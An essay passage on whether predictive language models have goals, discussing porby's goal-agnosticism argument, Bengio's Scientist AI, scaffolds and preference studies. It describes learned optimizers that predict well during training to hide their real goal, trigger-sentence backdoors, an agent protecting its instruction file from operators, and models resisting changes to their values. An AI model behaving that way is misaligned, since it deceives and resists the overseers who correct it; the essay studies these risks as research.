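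Training won't remove every inconsistency. *One path to coherence* argues that a powerful predictor will probably resolve the rest without settling on a goal. An agent with circular preferences can't use those preferences to decide how to break the cycle, because if they contained the answer there would be no cycle. But it can keep its behavior and resolve the inconsistency by ranking its responses to offers instead of the things on offer, which porby calls conditionalization.

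porby doubts that a person would want to resolve a cycle of inconsistent preferences by making them conditional. Her preferences about the world are connected, so the change could also make other preferences conditional that she would hate to lose. A predictor's preferences are nearly all conditional already, and a fixed preference about the world would conflict with a great many of them. So if the process that removes the inconsistencies also favors simple changes, making the fixed preference conditional is the simplest fix. porby doesn't claim that mathematics requires it.

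Conditionalizing also doesn't stop the man with circular preferences from losing pennies, while someone who fixed the cycle by ranking A above B above C keeps his money. If richer agents survive better or control more of their surroundings, agents that care about money will come to dominate. porby accepts this and says that goal-agnostic systems lose such competitions because they don't try to preserve themselves. His argument therefore applies to the pressure a predictor faces from its own training, but not to selection from outside.

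### What the loss leaves open

A network can also score well without becoming what its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues cite *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) for the possibility that a network develops its own optimizer, which then pursues goals that training never rewarded.

A copy of an honest predictor could behave identically except when the prompt contains one particular sentence. If that sentence never occurs in the training data, the two get exactly the same loss on every training text, so the loss cannot favor either one. In the most worrying version, the network knows that it is in training and predicts well so that its developers will not change its real goal.

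porby agrees that such networks are possible, and asks how training would ever arrive at one. A network that develops a stray goal early on isn't yet capable of hiding it, so the goal spoils predictions and training removes it. The most likely route he can think of has several steps. The network develops a general optimizer that is easy to point at any target, and uses it for a large share of its predictions. It becomes capable of recognizing that it is in training. Then the optimizer's target flips from prediction to something else, with good prediction as a cover. He doubts that training would favor such an optimizer, that the flip would happen too fast for training to reverse, and that the network would predict equally well with a more complicated job.

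porby also thinks the risk depends on how much room a network has between input and output. He imagines a predictor that sends each input into a simulated fantasy world, where a hero spends several years fighting through a labyrinth and returns with a scroll of 50,257 runes. A mad wizard in that world might guess what is happening and make his own plans. porby expects designs with less room to win out because they are probably easier to train and more efficient.

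The early-removal argument works against goals that make predictions worse, but not against the copy with the trigger sentence, whose odd behavior has no effect on the training loss. Against that copy, porby has to rely on his expectation that a network with limited capacity will lose whatever doesn't help it predict. He may well be right, but only experiments can support a claim about how networks develop. For inputs far from the training data, he expects mostly noise, with some regions where the behavior resembles various agents that have no reason to share a goal.

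### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The two-token argument depended on text that the forecast couldn't affect, but a published forecast about a bank can affect whether the bank fails. Let *f*(*q*) be the chance that the bank fails after a forecaster announces that the chance is *q*. If *q* is below one half, depositors stay calm and *f*(*q*) = 0.05. If *q* is one half or more, they rush to withdraw their money and *f*(*q*) = 0.95. A forecast is self-consistent if *q* = *f*(*q*), which is true of both 0.05 and 0.95. Both have an expected loss of about 0.199 nats, so the forecaster can't choose between them based on accuracy, even though the bank will probably survive if it announces 0.05 and fail if it announces 0.95.

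If panic made failure 99 percent likely, the alarming forecast of 0.99 would have an expected loss of only 0.056. A predictor that learned from the outcomes of its own published forecasts would do better by causing the run. Researchers call forecasting that influences its own outcome performative prediction. Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent, as when a warning about an epidemic makes people careful enough to prevent it.

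porby accepts that a predictor has extra freedom here. He says that a prompt nearly always contains enough information to narrow the choice, and that a predictor would have to be bent a long way toward harmful answers before it chose them consistently. For a "weak" demonstration, he ran a prompt about such a prediction eight times on ChatGPT with GPT-4. It answered "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice and three other words once each. The answers do cluster around a theme, but eight runs of a word game are poor evidence about forecasts that could start a bank run.

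*One path to coherence* describes how an ideal predictor would handle cases where its forecast can influence the outcome. It would forecast as if some unknown predictor other than itself would influence the outcome. It then could not pick a favorite future unless every possible predictor would pick the same one. The paper suggests that training favors this behavior less strongly than it favors ordinary conditional prediction, and proposes that developers constrain such forecasts by some other means.

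### Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design meant to produce a predictor without goals. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing it. The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some background information. Its target is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a neutral view and updating on a fixed set of data.

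Software would rewrite most sentences in the training data as records of who said what, and when. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become the true record that Ptolemy wrote it. The Predictor would also have to estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth could explain why he wrote it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would start to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

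This step, called contextualization, is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating human drives. It would turn a sentence like "please don't switch me off" into a fact about whoever said it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* mentions a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviors makes models more likely to behave in those ways.

Consequence invariance is a rule meant to prevent steering. Developers may not reward, rank or select a Predictor by what happens after people use its answers, or even choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after release. They may add records of the effects they observe to the data for a later training run. The rule extends the fixed-text condition from the two-token example to the whole training process.

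For forecasts that influence events, the developers would ask only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the Predictor announced 5 percent. Ordinary software would then choose which self-consistent forecast to publish, and it could choose the one with the lower predicted harm. This is a preference about the world, but it is written into software rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

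They also use a broader idea of preference than porby does. They say a classifier has a preference if its developers count one class double. When two classes are equally likely, such a classifier would give the favored one a probability of 67 percent. By porby's standard it wants nothing, because it only overestimates the favored class and does nothing to make that class more common.

### A marker on a number line

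Bengio and colleagues (2026) also define consequence invariance as a mathematical symmetry. If swapping some possible futures leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, the Predictor must give the same answer to a question and to its swapped version.

In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. If the Predictor announces a chance between 25 and 75 percent that the marker will step right, that becomes the true chance. Any forecast in this range is accurate, so a Predictor could steer the marker toward +5 by announcing 75 percent whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right. The symmetry rules this out because left and right are interchangeable, so a pull toward +5 would require an equal pull toward −5.

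A Predictor that always pushes the marker back toward 0 still passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Such a Predictor would bring about the same outcome from many starting points, so it would meet Soares's test for wanting. Consequence invariance therefore rules out many particular goals, but it doesn't guarantee that a system wants nothing in Soares's sense.

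### How rare a dangerous Predictor would be

Even without a signal that rewards steering, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. By "dangerous", Bengio and colleagues mean that its answers would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set limit, even though a filter withholds any answer that the Predictor itself rates as too risky. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar loss. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any band before training, and *C* the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction. Then

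chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines if we assume that *C* is finite. The hard part is showing that the product of *R* and *C* is small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor that checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

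They warn that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one short rule, such as "approve whatever makes the user more dependent", could produce all 10,000 errors at once. Similarly, a random table would rarely send the robot to the same tile from all ten tiles, but a learner that favors short rules would find "go to tile 7" much more often. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. This is reassuring only if neither the random starting point nor the training favors agentic predictors.

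Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the training favors the dangerous part. They also require a minimum share of the training questions to be about that harm, so that a rule like the chatbot one would increase the loss. The Predictor can also answer through written explanations and has to assign probabilities to their steps, so a hidden plan should either appear in the explanations or cause errors. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that it never expresses in words. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

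Much of the design is also still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the contextualization software but don't give a finished algorithm, and they don't want to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned from raw text. Their proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the proposal doesn't adequately consider what would happen if it succeeded. Fornasiere and colleagues do say that access would need to be restricted so that users could not, for example, ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one part of a larger safety system, in which an agent might propose a software patch and the Predictor would forecast the patch's effects.

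Consequence invariance may be hardest to maintain over several generations of Predictors. Bengio and colleagues say that the outcomes of using one Predictor must not shape the selection of future ones. But if a laboratory trained a new Predictor every year and kept the methods that produced the ones that served its users best, it would be selecting Predictors by their consequences, even if no single training run broke the rule.

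## Which system is being described: the model, the character it plays or the agent built on it

According to porby, a thermostat is goal agnostic, but the same thermostat with its dial fixed at 72 is not, because the agent being described then includes the dial's setting. When a commenter raised the example, porby replied that it's important to draw a box around the agent one is talking about.

In the notation from the ten tiles, a thermostat's preferences are v_x(s) = −|T − x|, where x is the dial setting and T is the temperature of the room. The value is higher the closer the room is to the setting. If the dial stays at 72, the function becomes −|T − 72|, which ranks temperatures in the same order whatever else happens. In general, fixing an input turns a preference that depends on it into an unconditional preference of the larger system.

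This works only if there was already a conditional preference about the world. If someone glues the L card in front of the letter program's camera, the program always outputs "left" but still has no preference about where the robot ends up.

Fixing part of an ideal text predictor's prompt can give it a target in the world. On porby's account it should not, because the predictor resembles the letter program. Suppose, for example, that every prompt opens with the names of two grandmasters and only the position on the board varies. For each position, the predictor ranks highest the moves that a grandmaster would probably play. The shortest description of this long list of moves is that they lead toward checkmate, just as "go to tile 7" was shorter than the table of moves it summarized. The target appears only when we hold the names fixed, because no such target shortens the description of what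 the predictor does across all prompts.

People who argue about what a language model wants may have any of four boundaries in mind:

| Boundary | What is inside | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | the training software, its data and its measure of error | the state of the network |
| Trained model | the finished network | the whole prompt |
| Character | the network and the opening of a prompt | the text that follows, such as an opponent's moves |
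| Scaffold | the network, its standing instructions and the software that carries out its outputs | events in the world |

Whether a thermostat counts as goal-directed depends on where we draw the boundary, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Two people who agree about the boundary and about what can still vary have little left to dispute about the thermostat. The need to choose a boundary therefore doesn't by itself support Rajcic and Søgaard's view that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

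### The training process

Training software reduces whatever measure of error a developer gives it, so by itself it is like a thermostat with no setting. Once the data and the measure of error are fixed, its target is a network with low error. The network is outside the training software, so porby counts this target as a preference about the external world. If an engineer scrambled some of the network's internal numbers halfway through, training would bring the error back down.

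The finished network doesn't have this preference. If someone scrambles its numbers after training has ended, it predicts worse. The commenter couldn't see why porby treated the training process and the model differently, since one could describe both as preferring that the model be goal agnostic. porby replied that the model is goal agnostic but does nothing to become or stay that way. In his view, a training process that isn't goal agnostic can produce a goal-agnostic predictor.

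Earlier in the exchange, the commenter had asked porby to imagine billions of clones of himself, each raised differently until the experimenter was statistically satisfied with the recipe, and to say which unconditional preferences would remain. porby replied that the resulting person would still be human, and so presumably not goal agnostic. How the preferences arose doesn't matter, because the conditions have to be inside the agent being considered. A person's upbringing was once an input, but nobody can change it by the time she is an adult. We could treat the genes and every upbringing they might have had as a single system, and that collection might share few preferences, but nobody will ever interact with the whole collection.

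By the same reasoning, the laboratory that keeps whichever Predictors serve its users best may be trying to satisfy those users through a series of Predictors, none of which has that aim.

### The trained model

At the second boundary, everything in the prompt can vary. porby points out that making a model like this do anything in particular takes some effort. With an empty prompt, an ideal predictor produces "some string pulled from the nether distribution".

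This holds for a model that learned from very varied data. The predictor in the *FAQ* that learned to predict only one woman isn't goal agnostic, because she isn't. A broad model whose prompt describes the same woman in great detail might produce the same text as that predictor for pages. But if someone replaces the prompt with a temperature log, the broad model continues the log, while the one-person predictor outputs what she would do if somebody handed it to her.

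The broad model received the woman's personality as an input, while narrow training built it into the other model. porby treats these as two ways to get the same result. A predictor will produce disasters whether a developer trains it only on disasters or trains it broadly and then prompts it until disasters are all it predicts.

In a harder case, between these two, a developer prompts one predictor to play strong chess and trains a second predictor to copy its outputs. porby's answer to whether the second is goal agnostic begins "Maybe? Probably?" If the training also included many inputs unrelated to chess and paired them with reasonable continuations, the copy has learned to play chess only when the input calls for it. If the training included no other inputs, the copy has much more room for unconditional preferences. porby still wouldn't expect it to be a chess fanatic, because it learned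 to imitate chess moves, not to maximize wins.

Training a model to be an assistant is a milder version of the same thing. A developer can get a rough assistant out of a pretrained model by opening the prompt with sample conversations. Further training makes those conversations unnecessary, which moves part of the prompt inside the model. How far this goes in a given model is an empirical question outside the scope of the boundary rule.

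### The character

When a goal-agnostic system plays chess to win, porby attributes the goal to the character the system is playing. Someone predicting the system's next output during a game would do better to expect strong moves than terrible moves or unrelated text, such as a recipe.

He doubts, though, that the character has a deep desire to win. He thinks it is closer to an oddly shaped machine for reproducing the record of a chess game at whatever skill level the context implies. Prompting for more skill doesn't turn it into a system that will do anything to win, because the model still draws on what it has learned about chess players, and grandmasters very rarely harm anyone to avoid losing.

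The distinction between a model and its characters is older than the *FAQ*. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits the general idea to several earlier writers, including janus, a pseudonymous writer who in 2022 called predictive models simulators and the things they produce simulacra, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 described chatbots as role-playing.

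Marks and his coauthors, writing for Anthropic, give the example of a story completed by a pretrained model. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice president's job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. We can't explain what David does without saying what he wants, but that doesn't mean the network wants to be a vice president. Given a slightly different opening, it might have made David generous.

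Their main claim is that pretraining teaches a model to produce many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish this character from the AI assistant, the whole system that a company releases. In their view, it is sensible to attribute goals to the Assistant even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the network.

They leave open whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behavior comes from this character. On one view, the network is like an operating system or the laws of physics, which don't use people for purposes of their own. On the opposite view, the network is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, and it could take the mask off. (People in the field call the creature a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.)

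An intermediate case shows most clearly why a conclusion about the characters may not apply to the whole system. Suppose a company trains a system to keep users engaged. The network might learn a crude mechanism that switches characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character could be sincere, and none would need to care whether the user stays, but the system as a whole would be working to keep her there.

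Marks and colleagues describe a similar case with lying. Training pushes a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could do this by playing a well-informed character who lies. It could also switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and whose denial is honest. The system would then deceive the user even though none of its characters lies.

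Models' behavior outside ordinary conversations gives some evidence about how far the Assistant extends. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a data file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, as a pretrained model might.

A second test had a different result. In the prompt, the user described a coin flip that would decide between two tasks, and the text stopped just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, a kind of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, it favored the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the pretrained model it came from typically gave each side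 about 50 percent.

Marks and colleagues think several of their views could explain this. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other text. In either case, a preference showed up where the Assistant wasn't speaking, so it depends less on the prompt than one might have supposed. For porby's definition, this matters more than which explanation is right. The preference may still be about what the page contains rather than about water supplies.

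### The scaffold

A scaffold can add a goal without changing the network. Suppose a short program sends the model a prompt that begins with the line "keep the web server running", followed by a report on the server's condition and a request for the next command. The program runs the command the model outputs, then repeats the process with a new report. For each prompt, the model outputs the command that a competent administrator would probably type. If the server crashes, the next report shows the crash and the model outputs a command to restart it.

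The loop also makes the system persistent. If each command has an independent 60 percent chance of fixing the server, a loop that allows five attempts fixes it 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). In the behaviorist sense that Soares uses, the loop wants the server up much more than the model alone does, and much of that wanting comes from a dozen lines of ordinary code. If someone changes the top line to "keep the web server off", the same network will help do that.

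porby accepts this. He says that wrapping a goal-agnostic system in trivial scaffolding, or combining several such systems, may or may not produce something goal agnostic, depending on what the result is. About useful agents he is more definite. He expects that the agents people actually build on such systems will almost never be goal agnostic, even when the model running them is.

A reader of the *FAQ* suggested that such a system might also do vast and irreversible damage without any part of it having that goal, because it failed to account for its own power. porby classifies this as accidental misuse by people, who would have failed to build an agent that checks before doing anything drastic. People may be the right ones to blame, but the system could still cause harm even if there is no harmful goal at any of the four boundaries.

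An outer layer can restrain goals as well as add them. The boss who keeps restarting porby's digital brain, for instance, overrides porby's preferences without removing them. A simpler example is a room with a heater that runs whenever the temperature is below 72 degrees and a weaker cooler that runs whenever it is above 65. Together they hold the room at about 72. The cooler's target has no visible effect on the temperature, but if the heater breaks on a warm day, the room will drop to 65.

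For the same reason, a filter that blocks a model's worst outputs doesn't show that the model has no preferences behind them. Whether the filtered system has any is a separate question. porby allows that a goal-agnostic system could in principle contain a goal-seeker. If someone gave a strong maximizer the goal of acting exactly as a goal-agnostic system would, and it succeeded, one could correctly call the system as a whole goal agnostic.

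### Whether only the effects matter

The skeptic in the *FAQ* objects to focusing on the boundaries between model, character and agent. As the skeptic says of chess, "The endpoint is the same!" If a character or a scaffold pursues a goal, people have to live with what it does, even if the network inside wants nothing.

porby replies that the endpoint can be the same for one task and very different elsewhere, because it matters where the capability comes from. He imagines a computer of unlimited power that searches every possible sequence of actions for the one least likely to end in a loss at chess to a human. It has no other considerations. This machine won't lose, but one excellent way never to lose to a human is to make sure that no human can play. A predictor with a prompt for superhuman chess would, by default, just play superhuman chess.

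The skeptic points out that someone with the same computer could get the predictor to produce the world-destroying sequence too, and porby agrees. But he thinks somebody would have to make the predictor do it, whereas the search machine is a problem as soon as someone turns it on.

porby also argues that the inner boundary matters for detecting deception. A system that wants something its developers would object to has a reason to make its internal workings hard to read. A goal-agnostic model has no such reason, even while producing a deceptive character, as long as nobody trains it on the results or rewards it for how its internals look to an inspector. Researchers who examine the network would then have a fair chance of seeing the deception. He adds that readable internals won't matter much if people let a very capable deceptive character run freely.

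His reply is convincing about what a model will do under other inputs, which a company needs to know before it puts the model into a new product. It is much less useful to someone dealing with a scaffold that is already running on a bad instruction. For that person, the instruction is part of the system, and the model's harmlessness under other prompts matters only if she can still change the instruction.

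Whether an operator can redirect the system may depend on the scaffold. If the instruction "keep the web server running" is in a file that the system can edit, a sufficiently capable version has a reason to protect the file, since a different instruction might lead to the server going down. The model itself would be as easy to redirect as before, but the operator would have to overcome the agent's protection of the file to give the model a new prompt. Companies have commercial reasons to build agents with this kind of access, so the case isn't far-fetched.

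## What tests of trained systems show about their goals

An operator who regains control of an agent's instructions can redirect it only if the underlying model has no goal of its own that persists under the new prompt. By porby's definition, a goal-agnostic model has no such goal. The strongest evidence that a model isn't goal agnostic would therefore be a preference about the outside world that persists across unrelated prompts and contrary instructions.

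A tester who suspects that a model prefers to stay in service could ask it to fix a bug, plan a menu and sort some files. Each task has two equally good answers, but one would also delay the launch of the model's successor, and the model has enough information to notice this. If the model has no preference about the delay, it should pick that answer about as often as it does when there is no successor. The tester could then repeat the tasks with an instruction to help the successor launch.

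A model that favors the delaying answer in every kind of task has something close to an unconditional preference. If it does so only in conversation, the preference is conditional, and porby's definition permits it. Telling the model to choose otherwise mainly shows how strong the preference is. A model that obeys may still have the preference, just as porby still disliked bread when he chose the garlic bread.

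In the *FAQ*, porby says he can't use toy-scale experiments to prove that future language models will be goal agnostic, but that evidence to the contrary would be "a huge update". He spent part of his research looking for such evidence. He was about 90 percent confident that reality would be closer to his expectations than to those of his imaginary skeptic.

### What porby expected from later training

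porby expected the training that produces an assistant to cause only slight departures from goal agnosticism. Besides building in the assistant's values, the training might prune away some of what the model had used for other purposes, so the assistant would behave a little differently on unfamiliar inputs from a pretrained model with a prompt to play the same character. He thought the difference would look more like noise than like a new aim. He also mentioned that human ratings could teach odd lessons, for example that the model should behave like a bureaucrat.

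porby was more worried about heavy reinforcement learning with a distant, sparse reward, such as a single score at the end of a long task. A model trained this way has to learn intermediate steps, but the reward doesn't specify which ones. He says nobody would know what goals the model had learned, because so many different goals would fit the same reward.

This kind of training is much easier when it starts with a capable model. If success takes twenty correct steps in a row, an untrained network that gets each step right one time in ten will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it will never earn a reward. A pretrained model that gets each step right nine times in ten will succeed in about 12 percent of attempts, which is often enough for the training to reinforce success. porby suspected that such training would make models useless before it made them dangerous, but he wasn't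 sure, and he wanted developers to use more constrained methods. Developers have since relied heavily on this training, so his warning may describe current models better than his reassurance about GPT-4.

### Agent or device

If a system has a goal, assuming that goal should help us predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. Their example is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons, and they describe its path in two ways.

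As a device, the triangle reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, which allows 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, different sets of fixed reactions. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. Let *D* be the probability of the observed path averaged over all the device descriptions, and *A* the probability averaged over all the agent descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, then

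P(agent | path) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

This is the ten-tile comparison expressed in terms of probability. The device descriptions can fit nearly any path, so they must spread their probability over many paths, while a goal concentrates it on a few.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description, a difference of just under 10 bits. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was only 36 steps away, the agent description was still favored by nearly 100,000 to 1, because a device would have had great trouble getting there at all. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent description. After 100 random moves, the probability of a device was 92 percent, although neither description predicted the moves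 well.

A path on which the triangle changed targets halfway gave the most useful result for porby's purposes. An agent description with one fixed goal predicted this path much worse than the device description did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent description predicted the path much better than the device description. A tester who considers only fixed goals can therefore mistake a system with changing goals for one that has none. The fixed-goal description is still the right one to use when testing for an unconditional preference.

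The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so these paths show neither kind of preference in a trained system. Their agent descriptions also include only four goals. A triangle that went straight to an empty corner would look like a rather poor agent because the corner is not one of those goals.

### Mice that follow instructions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how far a goal improves prediction over pure guessing. In their example, cheese is on the left or the right with equal chance, and a mouse moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

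1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. Build a set of predictors that assume the mouse pursues this goal with some level of skill, and that are otherwise as random as possible.
3. Keep the predictor whose assumed skill fits the mouse best. Here it expects the mouse to go toward the cheese 80 percent of the time.
4. Take that predictor's average log probability for the mouse's moves and subtract the average for a coin flip.

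The result is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score measures how strongly the mouse's behavior depends on the cheese, so a mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goal of a system that takes instructions has to include the instruction. This lets us separate conditional from unconditional preferences. For example, we could put cheese on one side and a shoe on the other, and hold up a card that names the cheese half the time and the shoe the other half. We could then calculate one score for "get the cheese" and another for "get whatever the card names".

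| Mouse | Takes cheese when the card says "cheese" | Takes cheese when the card says "shoe" | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "get what the card names" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Obsessed with cheese | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mostly obsessed | 100% | 80% | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The obedient mouse has a conditional preference, while the obsessed one keeps its preference even when told otherwise. The third mouse resembles an assistant that keeps its values under most prompts. If the tester never shows the "shoe" card, the first three mice look the same.

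MacDermott and colleagues tested their method on small grid worlds. As they made a program's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. The score for reaching the target area also fell when they enlarged that area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the program is trying to achieve it. But a search over many possible goals still gave a high score, since the program always went to the nearest part of the target, which was consistent with a goal of reaching only that part.

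The method doesn't work well on a language model's text. If the goal can refer to the system's own outputs, as the conditional score u(x, y) does, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for wanting to output what it outputs. The tester therefore has to define the goal by something outside the model, such as whether a file still exists, and a low score may only mean that she chose the wrong thing. The score also depends on the situations in the test, so two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early move leads them into different situations.

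Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further problem that arises when there is more than one mouse. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This matters for language models because they often interact with people and other programs that also react to them.

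### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. For a 9-centimeter block that is 0.9 centimeters, and averaging nine measurements reduces it to 0.3. The experimenters first test how well the model measures when that is its only job. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally carefully during the larger task. If random towers average 15 centimeters,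 the simulated ones 17 and the model's real ones 16, the model scores 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor design.

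Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, including one in which a tower fell down and the model could choose whether to rebuild it. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that effort is partly a property of the model itself. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because those kept inventing the results of their own actions. Current models are much more capable, so the method will stay relevant longer than the scores.

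The models worked on towers because the prompt asked them to, so the scores show at most a conditional preference. A more persistent preference could explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. But porby's definition allows preferences about the model's own output, such as a preference for short answers.

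### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim that language models already have values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly in both orders to get a probability for each choice.

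They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ*ₓ* and a variance σ*ₓ*², and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if *x* is one unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

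The fit improved with model size. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, and they valued intermediate states according to where those states were likely to lead. This last effect disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic chances of moving from one state to another with unrealistic ones. When answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

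Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility to GPT-4o as a given number in another, and found that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

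These are preferences about the outside world, and they are surprisingly orderly. They would count against goal agnosticism only if they also persisted when the prompt changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the orderliness persisted when the question was translated into seven languages, when its wording or capitalization changed, when the options were relabeled, and when unrelated text came before it. This is evidence of persistence, but each time the model was answering the same kind of question as itself.

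Mazeika and colleagues also changed the prompt in a more telling way. To compare the models' politics with those of real people, they had one model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, answer as each of more than 30 politicians and political groups. The same network can therefore produce many different rankings, depending on whom the prompt tells it to answer as. Even if, as one could object, the model was predicting the politicians in those answers and speaking for itself in the others, the ranking in the others belongs to the assistant character. That makes it a conditional preference in porby's sense, even if the condition holds nearly all the time.

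Other studies find the answers less stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* lists earlier questionnaires on which models' answers shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions or the format of the reply, and it reports that a model's preferences change with its deployment context. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested models on moral questions in several phrasings and found inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden. A ranking that changes with context is conditional, so anyone looking for an unconditional preference should look for the part of the ranking that stays the same in every context.

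### Whether a ranking moves the model to do anything

A model can rank one outcome above another without doing anything to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models' rankings affect their work. The experimenters first worked out how each model ranked outcomes. They then gave the model a task and told it that its work would lead to either an outcome it ranked high or one it ranked low. Other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome the model had been told about.

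The models did no better work for the consequences they ranked high. The experiment included comparisons to check for other explanations, such as tasks on which extra effort makes no difference, judges who can't tell good work from bad, or models that ignore any mention of consequences. So the models wanted these outcomes in the sense of ranking them high, but the experiment found no sign that they wanted them in the sense of working harder for them. Ranking an outcome high without working harder for it is neither an unconditional nor a conditional preference in the sense that matters for danger, though a preference that doesn't improve an essay might still influence a choice between two actions.

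*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares models' stated preferences with preferences inferred from their decisions, such as how they trade false alarms against missed cases. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better. This is a reason for caution about *Utility Engineering*, which mainly asked models to state a preference, but also a reason not to dismiss the idea of model preferences when stated ones prove unreliable. The inferred preferences came from particular kinds of decision, so by themselves they show only conditional preferences.

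### A key without a door

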